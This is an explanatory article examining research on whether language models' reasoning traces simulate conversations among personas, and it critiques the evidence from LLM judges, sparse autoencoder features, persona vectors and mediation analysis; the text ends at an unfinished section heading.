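# Whether language models' reasoning traces contain social roles that aid problem-solving

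## Reasoning traces and the claim that they contain social roles

A language model is a program that writes text one small piece, or token, at a time. Before answering a question, some models write a long preliminary text, which researchers call a reasoning trace or chain of thought. On a hard problem, the trace can run to thousands of tokens. Much of it reads like conversation, with questions followed by answers, objections to the previous line, changes of plan, and an occasional "Wait".

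In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), Kim, Lai and three colleagues at Google, the University of Chicago and the Santa Fe Institute argue that a single reasoning trace can simulate an exchange among several perspectives with different personalities and expertise. They call this a "society of thought" and argue that it helps models get answers right. If they are right, developers would have reason to train models to argue with themselves, and researchers would need to account for these exchanges when explaining how models reason.

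### How models come to write long traces

Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a vast body of text, mostly web pages and books. Further training on requests and good replies turns a base model into an instruction-tuned model, which does roughly what a user asks. A reasoning model gets a different kind of training, usually reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems and a scoring rule rewards the attempts that end in the right answer.

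DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, described one such procedure in detail. The Chinese company started from its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and gave it a short template about an assistant who first thinks a question through "in the mind" and then replies. For every question the model wrote 16 attempts. An attempt earned reward for a correct final answer and for keeping the reasoning and the answer inside the proper markers, and for nothing else. The training algorithm then compared each attempt with the others on the same question:

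A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward of attempt i, and A_i is its "advantage", which sets how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of that attempt's text. If all 16 attempts follow the format and four are correct, each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

The reward did not depend on length or style, but the traces grew steadily longer, and the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The word "wait" suddenly became common at one point in training. The model broke off while working on an equation with nested square roots, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and went back to the beginning. A plausible reason for the growth is that longer traces leave room to catch mistakes, so longer attempts succeeded more often. But every token in an attempt shares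 the same advantage, so a phrase that tends to appear in successful traces becomes more probable along with the calculation that produced the answer, whether or not the phrase helped. A rise in conversational wording under reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that the wording helps the model solve problems.

DeepSeek called this model R1-Zero. Its traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so for R1 the company had human annotators rewrite some of them in a more natural, conversational style. A language model rewrote more traces in the same style, and DeepSeek trained the base model on thousands of the results before reinforcement learning began. R1 writes "I" more often than R1-Zero, which tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. DeepSeek warns that the vivid patterns in the traces "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics".

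To see what sets reasoning models apart, Kim and colleagues compared them with related instruction-tuned models of the same size: DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model, and QwQ-32B with Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct. All the models wrote out their reasoning on the same 8,262 problems, so the study compares two kinds of reasoning trace.

### The Countdown puzzle

Many of the experiments on reasoning use a small arithmetic game in which the player gets a few numbers and must combine them to reach a target, using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) requires the player to use each number exactly once and allows the result of one step to be used in the next. Kim and colleagues told their models that each number "can only be used once", which leaves open whether every number must be used. With the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and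 a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

A puzzle with four numbers can be played in 1,152 ways. The player first combines one of six pairs using one of four operations, so there are 24 possible first moves. Three numbers then remain, with 12 possible moves, and then two, with 4. A researcher can analyse this many sequences, but there are too many for a player to rely on lucky guesses.

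Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, chose Countdown because success depends more on search than on mathematical knowledge. They trained two small base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with identical reinforcement learning. Both started with low accuracy, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%. They attribute the gap to four cognitive behaviours: verification (checking a result), backtracking (dropping an approach that fails), subgoal setting (splitting a problem into steps) and backward chaining (working from the target back to the given numbers). Qwen's traces showed these behaviours before training, while Llama's mostly did not, and reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviours that already appear in successful attempts.

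None of the four definitions mentions a speaker. They give a simpler account of the same text, and a social account has to explain something they leave out.

### The society-of-thought thesis

Kim and colleagues propose that models may verify and backtrack through simulated conversation, though they do not dispute that these strategies matter in themselves. They look in the traces for four conversational behaviours (question-answering, shifts of perspective, conflicts of perspective and the reconciliation of conflicting views). They also look for twelve "socio-emotional roles", the kinds of act that Robert Bales catalogued in human discussion groups. These roles form four groups: asking, giving, positive reactions such as agreeing, and negative reactions such as disagreeing. In their view, reasoning models outperform related models partly because they set differing perspectives against one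 another in their traces, and extra length alone would not be enough to explain the difference.

The idea is much older than language models, and Kim and colleagues trace its history in their introduction. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue in *The Enigma of Reason* that human reasoning evolved mainly as a social process, through argument between people with different views. The Russian literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin described thought as an internalized conversation. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, proposed in *Society of Mind* (1987) that intelligence emerges from the interaction of many agents.

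Kim and colleagues also cite research on teams, which found that groups beat individuals on a wide range of reasoning tasks and that variety in expertise and personality helps, especially when dissent is sincere. Other researchers had already tried to get this benefit by making several models debate. The new claim is that something similar happens within one model's trace without anyone asking for it. The analogy is limited, though, because human teams gain partly by pooling what different members know, whereas every voice in a trace comes from the same network with the same training. Any benefit from a society of thought would have to come from better use of what the model already contains.

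Kim and colleagues also say that this social reasoning "emerges autonomously" from reinforcement learning, without human supervision or fine-tuning that asks for it. For R1, this is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's own account, in which annotators put a conversational style into the training data before reinforcement learning. Kim and colleagues studied a later release, R1-0528, but the style probably carried over. Their separate training experiment avoids this problem because it starts from a base model, so it is better evidence for spontaneous emergence.

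### Presence, association and cause

The thesis combines three easily confused claims: that traces contain role-like language, that this language accompanies correct answers, and that it causes them.

To show that reasoning traces contain the language of social roles, researchers need definitions clear enough for independent readers to agree on, a count over many traces, and other models for comparison. They also need to adjust the count for length, because a longer text contains more of almost everything. They don't need to check whether the answers are right.

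It is harder to show that conversational traces are associated with correct answers. Kim and colleagues find that R1's traces are more conversational on harder problems, which models also tend to get wrong. Simply comparing conversational traces with plain ones could therefore hide a real benefit, or even suggest that conversation does harm. Comparing traces on the same problem helps. Even then, R1 differs from V3 in many ways besides how conversational its traces are, and any of those differences might account for the better answers.

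Only an intervention can establish whether role-like language improves accuracy. A researcher changes that language, holds everything else as constant as possible, and measures whether accuracy changes. The researcher can intervene on the model's internal activity, the training data or the text itself. Kim and colleagues tried the first two, and report that amplifying one conversation-related feature doubled accuracy on Countdown. Holding everything else constant is difficult because an intervention that adds objections will usually add checking too, which makes it unclear which of them affected accuracy. Even if added conversation raises accuracy, it may not be necessary, since models might do just as well by some other route.

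The paper's abstract makes the causal claim outright, saying that better reasoning "emerges" from simulated interaction. The closing discussion claims only that the social structure "might not be epiphenomenal", meaning it might be more than a by-product. This weaker wording seems closer to what experiments of this kind can support.

### What "role" can mean

The word "role" is also ambiguous. In one writing task, R1 had to reword the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire". Partway through its trace, R1 wrote, "But that adds 'deep-seated' which wasn't in the original."

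One can read that line in three ways. The first is as a way of phrasing, since it opens with "But" and has the form of an objection, as if someone else had made the suggestion. The second is as a job in the reasoning, which here is to compare a draft with the original and reject an addition. The third is as the speech of a character. The language model that Kim and colleagues used to label the traces found seven perspectives in this one and attributed the line to a "semantic fidelity checker", low in agreeableness and high in neuroticism.

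A model can check its work without describing the check in words. Early in training, the Qwen model studied by Gandhi and colleagues wrote out its checks, such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one candidate after another until something fitted, with no comment in between. The wording can also appear without a real check, as when a trace contains "Wait, let me check" and then repeats the same sum.

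Character is the most demanding sense of "role", because it requires the model to represent a distinct speaker internally, in a form that lasts beyond a single line and shapes what comes next. A trace's wording is poor evidence of such a representation. Kim and colleagues report that one of their trained models came to write "we", and take this as a sign that two simulated personas recognise themselves as a group. But mathematicians also write "we" in single-author papers, and R1-Zero favoured the same pronoun.

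Jack Clark nevertheless reads the result in this strong sense in *Import AI 444*, an issue of his AI newsletter. He connects it with a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, who described language models as simulators, and concludes that models must represent other perspectives, even other minds, to solve hard problems. Clark also calls DeepSeek-V3 a base model, but the V3 that Kim and colleagues tested was instruction-tuned, and their main comparison included no base models. The flat monologue of V3's traces could therefore be partly a product of instruction tuning, and may not be the state from which reinforcement learning started. Kim and colleagues themselves take no position on whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of such a discussion.

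### How researchers examine a trace and the model behind it

An LLM judge is a large language model that researchers prompt to label or score another model's text. Kim and colleagues gave Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro each trace and definitions of the conversational behaviours, and it returned a count for each behaviour. This makes it practical to label thousands of traces. But the judge can use only the text, and if a prompt asks how many perspectives a trace contains, it will return a number whether or not the question makes sense for that trace. Researchers therefore need to check its labels against human readers' labels and against conversations whose speakers are known.

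Other methods use the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of its network computes for every token. One can picture each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A feature is a direction in that space along which the activations tend to move when a recognisable kind of text comes up, such as an expression of surprise. Researchers can measure how active a feature is, and they can steer the model by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model is writing.

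To find features, researchers often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the activations of the first. It approximates the activations h as a sum, h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, where each d is a feature's direction and each a is its strength. Training keeps nearly all the strengths at zero for any given token. Kim and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features on a middle layer of DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a much smaller model that DeepSeek derived from R1, so their steering results do not come from R1 itself. The features are initially unlabeled. A language model generates a description of each one from passages in which it is active, and that description may be too broad or wrong.

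Ablation means removing or suppressing one component to see what depends on it. For example, Gandhi and colleagues trained Llama on sample traces full of the four cognitive behaviours, and after reinforcement learning it matched Qwen on Countdown. In a control condition, they replaced the reasoning in the samples with placeholder tokens of the same length. Llama then reached only 30 to 35%, about the same as without the samples, so the extra length had not produced the gain. However, the placeholder text lacked arithmetic and sentences as well as cognitive behaviours. An ablation of social roles would have to be much more selective, removing only the back-and-forth while keeping the same calculations and checks in the same order.

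## Inferring personas behind the text and looking for them inside the model

A trace can be full of questions and objections and still have a single author. To find out who might be speaking, Kim and colleagues asked Gemini-2.5-Pro to identify the separate personas behind each trace, which they usually call perspectives. This is harder than counting conversational behaviours, because the judge also has to decide which passages belong to the same speaker.

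### How the judge divides a trace into personas

The judge first reads the whole trace and decides how many perspectives it contains. For each perspective, it fills in a personality questionnaire from that point of view and writes a short description of the perspective's expertise. It then assigns every stretch of the trace to one of the perspectives.

The questionnaire is the BFI-10, a ten-item version of a standard test of the "Big Five" personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (a tendency to worry) and openness to new ideas. Each trait has two items, which the judge rates on a five-point scale from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly". The items for conscientiousness, for example, are "does a thorough job" and "tends to be lazy". The trait's score is the average of the two ratings, after the laziness rating is reversed.

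Two items per trait provide little evidence, and psychologists wrote them to describe people. One of the agreeableness items is "tends to find fault with others", and checking an earlier line means looking for faults in it. One of the neuroticism items is "gets nervous easily", and a passage full of "hmm" and "maybe" will look nervous. A persona with low agreeableness or high neuroticism may therefore just be a passage that contains checking or hesitant wording.

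In the trace where R1 rewords "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", for example, the judge identified seven perspectives and assigned three consecutive remarks to three of them. The first proposes a version with "deep-seated hatred" in it, the "semantic fidelity checker" objects to the addition, and the third concludes, "So, let's stick to the original meaning without adding extra adjectives." Elsewhere, one perspective mostly produces candidate sentences and another keeps returning to the instruction. The division is sensible, but it follows the function of each remark, and one person drafting a sentence alone would propose, object and settle in much the same way.

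The published annotation of this trace also contains one long passage twice. The judge splits it among five perspectives the first time and gives all of it to one of those five the second time. R1 may have repeated itself, or the judge may have copied the passage by mistake, but in either case the judge attributed the same words to different perspectives.

DeepSeek-V3 did the same exercise in one short paragraph, which the judge attributed to a single perspective. V3 also listed synonyms, flagged "burning fire" as redundant, and chose "hurled" and "flames". R1, with seven perspectives, produced "I hurled my hatred into the flames." In this case, the extra personas came with a longer record of the deliberation but made no visible difference to the result.

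### Measuring how much the personas differ

Kim and colleagues measure personality diversity separately for each trait, as the standard deviation of the scores within one trace:

P_j = √[ (1/N) Σ (v_ij − v̄_j)² ]

Here N is the number of perspectives, v_ij is the score of perspective i on trait j, and v̄_j is the average score on that trait. (The printed definition of the average leaves out the division by N, which must be a slip.) Their annotated chemistry trace, in which R1 works out the product of a multi-step synthesis, has five perspectives. These are the judge's scores on three of the traits:

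| Perspective | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 4.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Associative expert | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Visualizer | 3.0 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Critical verifier | 1.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Pragmatist | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| **Diversity (P_j)** | **1.10** | **1.11** | **1.47** |

The agreeableness scores average 3, so they differ from the average by 1, 1, 0, −2 and 0. The squares of these differences average 1.2, which gives a standard deviation of 1.10. Neuroticism has the widest spread, but almost all of it comes from the visualizer, which the judge describes as "struggling with complexity". Without that persona, the standard deviation for neuroticism would fall from 1.47 to 0.5.

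For expertise, they turn each of the judge's descriptions into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so that similar descriptions get similar lists. They then measure how far each embedding e_i lies from the average embedding ē:

E = √[ (1/N) Σ (1 − cos(e_i, ē)) ]

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The accompanying text describes E as a mean cosine distance, but the formula takes the square root of that mean. For two perspectives whose embeddings are equally long and at right angles, the mean distance is 0.29 and its square root is 0.54. Taking the square root doesn't change which of two traces counts as more diverse, but it changes the size of the gap between them.

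Both diversity measures are zero by definition when the judge finds only one perspective. Going by the published chart, the judge found an average of about three perspectives in a reasoning model's trace and between one and two in an instruction-tuned model's. A raw comparison of diversity would therefore largely reflect the difference in the number of perspectives. Kim and colleagues adjusted for this number when they compared personality, but their account of the expertise results doesn't mention the adjustment. It matters for expertise too, because the average distance from the centre tends to grow as more distinct descriptions are added.

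The table gives the estimated difference in diversity between each reasoning model and its instruction-tuned counterpart. A positive number means the reasoning model's perspectives vary more.

| Trait | R1 compared with V3 | QwQ-32B compared with Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | +0.567 | +0.825 |
| Agreeableness | +0.297 | +0.490 |
| Openness | +0.110 | +0.268 |
| Extraversion | +0.103 | +0.253 |
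| Conscientiousness | −0.291 | −0.402 |
| Expertise | +0.179 | +0.250 |

Kim and colleagues interpret the large differences in agreeableness and neuroticism as a sign that the perspectives challenge one another more often. They take the lower diversity in conscientiousness to mean that all the voices are engaged and dutiful. They also note that the pattern resembles findings about human teams, which tend to do better when members vary in extraversion and neuroticism and worse when they vary in conscientiousness.

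A single persistent and self-critical writer could also produce this pattern. The two largest differences are in the traits whose items best match doubt and fault-finding, and R1's traces contain more of both. Conscientiousness has little room to vary because almost any part of a long, careful solution will look thorough and not at all lazy. The chemistry trace, which includes a rather slack pragmatist, is an exception.

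The expertise scores have a similar problem. For the chemistry trace, the judge's "domain expertise" entries describe a planner, a verifier and a strategist, roles any chemist takes on while working on a problem. This is different from the diversity of a team in which one member knows physics and another knows finance.

The scores also don't always support the paper's descriptions. Kim and colleagues say their Qwen model had developed two distinct personas after 120 steps of reinforcement learning. They describe one as "high in Openness and Extraversion" and say that neuroticism marks the trace's reflections on whether the puzzle can be solved. In the annotated example from that step, the attempted sums are attributed to one persona and the remarks between them, such as "We are still not finding a solution," to the other. Neither persona scores above 2.0 for extraversion or 3.5 for openness,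 and both score 2.0 for neuroticism.

### Testing the judge on human debates

To check the judge, Kim and colleagues used transcripts of 1,196 Intelligence Squared debates, each with two to eight speakers. They removed the speaker labels, merged each debate into a single block of text, and asked the judge to recover the speakers.

The judge's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the true number of speakers and 0.89 with the true number of turns. These correlations show that the judge can distinguish larger debates from smaller ones, but its counts could still be wrong, since a judge that always counted one speaker too many could score just as well.

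They also tested whether the judge attributed the words to the right people. Since its "perspective 1" could be any of the debaters, they used whichever matching of perspectives to speakers produced the most agreement. The judge was right for 82% of the text with two speakers, 76% with three and 69% with four. Attributing every word to the most talkative person would score at least 50% in a two-person debate, so 82% is good but well short of perfect. When they weighted the results by the number of perspectives that the judge finds in reasoning traces, the average was 73%, which means the judge attributed about a quarter of the words to the wrong speaker even though the speakers were real.

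The test of expertise was weaker. The diversity of the judge's descriptions correlated at 0.55 with the diversity of the debaters' actual biographies. Kim and colleagues report no comparable test of the personality scores, although these differed most between models.

The debate test shows that the judge can usually find the speakers in a text that has several. But the claim about reasoning traces depends on the judge not finding several speakers in a text that has only one. The test could not measure how often the judge makes that mistake, because every debate in the collection had at least two speakers. Debates are also easier to divide by speaker than traces are, because debaters address one another, defend opposing positions and refer to their own careers.

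A better control would be a think-aloud protocol, a transcript of one person saying whatever comes to mind while solving a problem. Such transcripts often contain "no, wait" and "let's try something else", but they have only one speaker. The judge could compare them with R1's traces of similar length on similar problems. If it found one perspective in the transcripts and three in the traces, that would be good evidence that the traces contain more than ordinary self-correction. If it found three in both, the number would probably reflect stages of problem-solving.

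In the judge's favour, it doesn't split every trace into several perspectives, and it found a single one in V3's annotated traces. But those traces contain very little self-correction, the feature that might lead it to divide one speaker into several.

### Features for personality and expertise

The debates can only validate the judge's reading of text. To look for the same diversity inside a model, Kim and colleagues used their sparse autoencoder for DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B. GPT-4o-mini had already written one-line descriptions of the autoencoder's 32,768 features, and they had another language model score each description from 0 to 100 for its connection with personality or with expertise. With a cut-off of 50, they counted 5,455 features as personality-related and 15,436 as expertise-related.

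For each trace, they calculated two quantities. Coverage is the number of different features in a category that are active at least once anywhere in the trace. Entropy describes how evenly the activity is spread across those features, and the paper prints it as:

H_c = −Σ a_f log(a_f)

where a_f is the number of tokens on which feature f is active. This can't be right as printed, because entropy requires proportions that add up to 1. Suppose that two features are each active on four tokens. Each has a proportion of one half, and the entropy is log 2, or about 0.69. It stays at 0.69 if the text doubles in length and each feature is active on eight tokens. With raw counts, the formula gives −11.1 for the short text and −33.3 for the long one, so it mostly measures length, with the sign reversed. The reported increases in entropy are small and positive, which suggests that the actual calculation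 used proportions and that the mistake is only in the printed formula.

They then compared ordinary Countdown traces with traces written while they amplified the "surprise" feature that had doubled the model's accuracy. After adjusting for the puzzle and the length of the trace, the amplified traces activated about 316 more personality-related features and 391 more expertise-related ones. Entropy was also higher, by 0.262 for personality and 0.096 for expertise. If they used natural logarithms, the increase for personality is equivalent to spreading the activity evenly over about 30% more features.

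It's doubtful that these numbers measure personas. The expertise category contains 47% of all the features, including ones for programming terminology and financial concepts, and the two categories together make up almost two thirds of the dictionary. Any text with a more varied vocabulary will activate more of these features. An encyclopedia article that covers both banking and botany would have high expertise coverage even though it has no speakers. All the traces in this comparison are about the same arithmetic puzzle, so it isn't clear what different kinds of expertise they could contain.

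The personality category is narrower than the expertise category, and its coverage rose by a larger share of the category (5.8% compared with 2.5%), which is some evidence for a more specific effect. However, one of the features that became more active was described as "informal expressions of confusion or frustration". In the published example, the ordinary trace tersely summarises a failed attempt, while the amplified one begins "Okay, so I have this problem" and later includes "Hmm" and "Wait". A feature for informal confusion should respond to such words regardless of who is supposed to be saying them.

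The adjustment for length may also be too weak. Kim and colleagues used the logarithm of the number of words, but the number of different words in a text usually grows faster than that, and the number of active features probably does too. They also don't make clear whether they recorded the activations with the steering vector still added. If they did, the vector could have pushed some related features above zero. A simple control would be to calculate coverage for the 11,877 features they classified as neither personality nor expertise. If that coverage rose by a similar proportion, the amplified traces would just be more varied in general.

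The comparison without steering is even less direct. Kim and colleagues gave traces from R1, V3 and two Llama models to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and recorded that model's features as it processed the text. R1's traces had substantially higher coverage and entropy. These measurements describe how a different model processes the finished text, so they can't show what R1 represented while writing it. The method is closer to a second analysis of the text that uses an automated dictionary of features instead of the judge.

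### Following persona directions through a trace

Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues looked for personas more directly in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026). They chose the personas in advance and measured their presence at every token. They built on persona vectors, a technique from Runjin Chen and others (2025) that represents a character trait as a direction in a model's activations.

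To find such a direction, they give the model an instruction that encourages the trait, such as "Respond like a strategic planner", and then one that discourages it, such as "Do not plan or outline." They average the activations over each set of responses and subtract:

v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

The study uses about 2,000 responses for each vector. For models that write a reasoning trace, it averages only over the text after the trace, so the vectors come from final replies, even though the study later applies them to reasoning.

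Their eight personas come from the mathematician Alan Schoenfeld's account of the stages people go through when they solve problems. The interpreter reads the question, the analyst looks for its structure, the planner chooses an approach and the solver carries it out. The explorer tries alternatives, the verifier checks results, the monitor keeps track of progress and the arbiter commits to an answer. At each token t, the score for persona k is the length of the activation's projection onto that persona's vector:

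s_k,t = ⟨v_k, a_t⟩ / ‖v_k‖

Herrmann and colleagues call the eight scores, tracked over the whole response, the "polylogue". They stress that the word is shorthand for this signal and doesn't imply that the model contains separate agents or voices.

Four models with openly available weights answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering 14 subjects. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, Phi-4-reasoning and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B are reasoning models, and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct is an instruction-tuned model included for comparison.

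The eight vectors overlapped a good deal. Their effective rank, which would be 8 if the personas were fully independent and equally strong, was between 1.85 and 3.74. The solver and verifier vectors were especially close. Some of the overlap may be due to the method, since all the vectors come from the same instruction template, but these models don't appear to have a clearly separate direction for each role.

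On average, the interpreter was strongest at the start of a response, the explorer and solver were active in the middle, and the arbiter was strongest at the end. To see whether the directions matched the text, Herrmann and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct label each paragraph with one of the eight personas, then checked how high that persona ranked by activation. A paragraph scores 1 if its labelled persona comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on. Random guessing would average 0.34. A better baseline is to always rank the personas by how common their labels are, regardless of the activations.

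| Model | Match using activations | Match using label frequency | Accuracy without steering | Accuracy with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.35 | 0.59 | 63.3% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.51 | 0.50 | 62.3% | 64.5% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.54 | 0.49 | 53.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 0.47 | 0.51 | 44.4% | 48.8% |

The activations beat label frequency for only two of the four models, and for the DeepSeek model the margin was tiny. Herrmann and colleagues call the agreement weak and suggest that one label per paragraph may be too crude, because a paragraph can combine exploring, solving and checking. The instruction-tuned Qwen is a poor comparison because its activations were measured at layer 0, the first layer, where activations usually reflect little beyond the current word. Herrmann and colleagues had run the procedure that selected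 this layer on an earlier and mostly different set of personas, which they list among the study's limitations.

Next, they tested whether the polylogue could predict which answers were correct. They split each response into 20 successive parts and averaged each persona's score within each part. They also measured how much the scores varied and which persona dominated. A simple classifier trained on these measurements did fairly well on the reasoning models. But it did about as well when they replaced the persona vectors with eight random directions, so it could predict success without the personas.

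The strongest predictor for the DeepSeek model was a high monitor score at the last token, which was associated with wrong answers. Herrmann and colleagues take this to mean that a model still monitoring its own reasoning at the end has probably not solved the problem. But they capped each response at 3,072 tokens, which could instead explain the result. A trace that reached the cap would stop in the middle of its reasoning and be marked wrong, and the paper doesn't report how often this happened.

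Finally, they tried to use the predictions to intervene on the models. For each model, they took the five pairs of persona and paragraph most strongly associated with a correct or incorrect answer. While the model wrote the paragraph in each pair, they added the persona's vector to the activations or subtracted it. In one example, adding the arbiter's vector in the fourth paragraph made the DeepSeek model commit to an answer and stop reasoning.

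With only 504 questions per model, the improvements are about 4, 11 and 22 more correct answers, while Phi-4-reasoning lost about 73. Herrmann and colleagues give no significance estimates and advise caution about the smaller gains. They also didn't steer with random directions, so even the largest gain may be unrelated to the persona's meaning. If the length cap cut traces short, anything that made a model finish sooner could have raised its score.

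Even a complete success would have been limited evidence for a society of thought. "Explorer" and "verifier" are labels for cognitive behaviours, trying alternatives and checking results. The directions could track every stage of a solution perfectly even if the model contained no separate personas that could disagree with each other.

### What might be happening inside the model

At least three accounts of what produces a conversational trace are compatible with these findings.

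The simplest explanation is that the model has learned useful habits of speech. In its training text, "Wait" and "But" often come just before a correction, so writing one of these words makes a correction more likely. Reinforcement learning then strengthens the habit. On this account, the trace looks like a conversation only because its phrases come from conversations between people.

It is also possible that the model represents distinct reasoners with different roles, and that something like a real exchange takes place between them. This is plausible because language models can write dialogue for several characters and keep them distinct. Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah have argued that models learn to simulate many characters during initial training, and that later training shapes one of them into the assistant. But being able to simulate characters doesn't mean that a model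 does so without being asked.

Or the model may be working with several hypotheses or strategies at once, none of which belongs to a speaker. Because it can only write one token at a time, it has to switch between them in the text, and English ordinarily marks such switches with words like "but", "alternatively" and "wait". The trace would then reflect a real competition between ideas, but the reader would be adding the speakers.

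Different evidence would support each account. If habits of speech cause the improvement, then inserting the right phrase should improve a trace even when the model shows no sign of a rival idea beforehand. If competing hypotheses cause it, researchers should be able to detect a second candidate answer in the activations before any objection appears in the text. Distinct reasoners would have to produce a more specific pattern in the activations, one that recurs whenever the same persona speaks, whatever job it is doing. The semantic fidelity checker, for instance, should be recognizable when it proposes a sentence as well as when it rejects one. Neither study looked for such a pattern. Kim and colleagues counted features that respond to kinds of text, and Herrmann and colleagues defined each persona by its job from the start.

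## Whether roles accompany correct answers

Role-like language might help a model whether or not distinct speakers produce it. A natural next step is to check whether, among the traces that models write on their own, the more conversational ones come with better answers.

### More accurate models and harder problems

Roles and accuracy are strongly associated when different models are compared. R1 and QwQ-32B are more accurate than their instruction-tuned counterparts, and their traces contain far more conversational behaviours and socio-emotional roles. Kim and colleagues found that, on the same problem and after adjusting for length, R1's trace was about 35 percentage points more likely than V3's to contain at least two instances of question-answering. But this comparison covers only two pairs of models.

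Kim and colleagues also looked at whether R1 becomes more conversational when a problem is harder. They had Gemini-2.5-Pro rate each problem's difficulty from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), and they counted how many of the four instruction-tuned models got the problem wrong. The two measures had a moderate rank correlation of 0.53. The error count is a useful check because Gemini also labelled the traces, so the same bias could have affected both the labels and the difficulty ratings.

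On both measures, R1's conversational behaviours and most of its socio-emotional roles appeared on harder problems. The exceptions among the roles were giving opinions and giving orientation (stating or clarifying facts). Going by the published chart, average problem difficulty on the seven-point scale was roughly 3.6 when a behaviour was present and 2.3 when it was absent. R1's traces were strongly conversational on graduate-level science questions and difficult mathematics, but hardly conversational on simple Boolean logic exercises.

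Kim and colleagues conclude that harder problems lead models to reason more conversationally. That may be right, but the chart compares simple averages, and harder problems usually get longer traces, which have more room for every behaviour. The problems also differ in kind. A model can evaluate a Boolean expression by following a fixed procedure, which leaves little to argue about, whereas a chemistry question may depend on facts the model recalls unreliably. The pattern also doesn't show whether the conversation helped. A model might object to its own steps more often on hard problems because more of those steps are wrong.

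### How difficulty can mislead in both directions

An invented example shows why problem difficulty matters. Two models each attempt 100 easy problems and 100 hard ones. Conversational and plain traces are equally accurate at each level of difficulty, so conversation has no effect on accuracy.

| Model and problems | Conversational traces correct | Plain traces correct |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model, easy | 18 of 20 (90%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
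| Reasoning model, hard | 36 of 80 (45%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| **Reasoning model, all** | **54 of 100 (54%)** | **81 of 100 (81%)** |
| Instruction-tuned model, easy | 4 of 5 (80%) | 76 of 95 (80%) |
| Instruction-tuned model, hard | 3 of 15 (20%) | 17 of 85 (20%) |
| **Instruction-tuned model, all** | **7 of 20 (35%)** | **93 of 180 (52%)** |

The reasoning model's conversational traces are right 54% of the time and its plain ones 81%, because most of the conversational traces are about hard problems. The gap therefore doesn't show that conversation is harmful. Comparing the two models would suggest that conversation helps, since the reasoning model is conversational half the time and gets 67.5% of its answers right, while the instruction-tuned model is conversational a tenth of the time and gets 50% right.

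Comparing traces on the same problem removes the first mistake but not the second. The reasoning model does better on both easy and hard problems, and the table doesn't show why.

### Splitting the accuracy gap with mediation analysis

Kim and colleagues tried to work out how much of the accuracy gap runs through social behaviour. They used mediation analysis, which splits an effect into a part that passes through a measured intermediate variable, the mediator, and a part that doesn't:

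total effect = direct effect + a × b

Here, a is the effect of the cause on the mediator, and b is the effect of the mediator on the outcome when the cause is held constant.

Suppose a reasoning model is right 70% of the time and an instruction-tuned model 50%, so the total effect is 0.20. The reasoning model's traces contain four more objections on average, so a = 4. Among traces from the same type of model, each extra objection goes with a two-percentage-point rise in accuracy, so b = 0.02. The indirect effect is 4 × 0.02 = 0.08, and the remaining 0.12 is the direct effect. In this example, objections would account for 40% of the gap.

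The actual analysis has many mediators. It places eight social measures (the four conversational behaviours and the four groups of socio-emotional roles) and four cognitive behaviours between the type of model and accuracy. In slightly simplified notation, the main equation is:

Correct = β·R + Σ δ_k·Social_k + Σ θ_c·Cog_c + γ·log(length) + error

R is 1 for a reasoning model and 0 for an instruction-tuned one. Social_k and Cog_c are the judge's counts of each behaviour, and β is the direct effect. Other equations estimate how much the type of model changes each social count (λ_k) and how much each social count changes each cognitive one (ψ_ck). The social path is then the sum of all the products λ_k·δ_k, just like a × b in the example. The path that goes through social behaviour and then cognitive behaviour multiplies three numbers, λ_k·ψ_ck·θ_c. (The printed formula has δ_k in place of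 λ_k, which looks like a slip.)

The published estimates for R1 are:

| Path from model type to accuracy | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Direct | 0.06 |
| Through social behaviours | 0.07 |
| Through social and then cognitive behaviours | 0.01 |
| Through cognitive behaviours alone | about 0 |
| **Sum of the paths** | **0.14** |
| **Reported total effect** | **0.26** |

Kim and colleagues define the total effect as the sum of the four paths, so the last two rows should match. They differ by 0.12, which is too much to come from rounding. The reported total may include a path through the length of the trace that isn't in the published list, but this is a guess.

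### What "more than 20%" means

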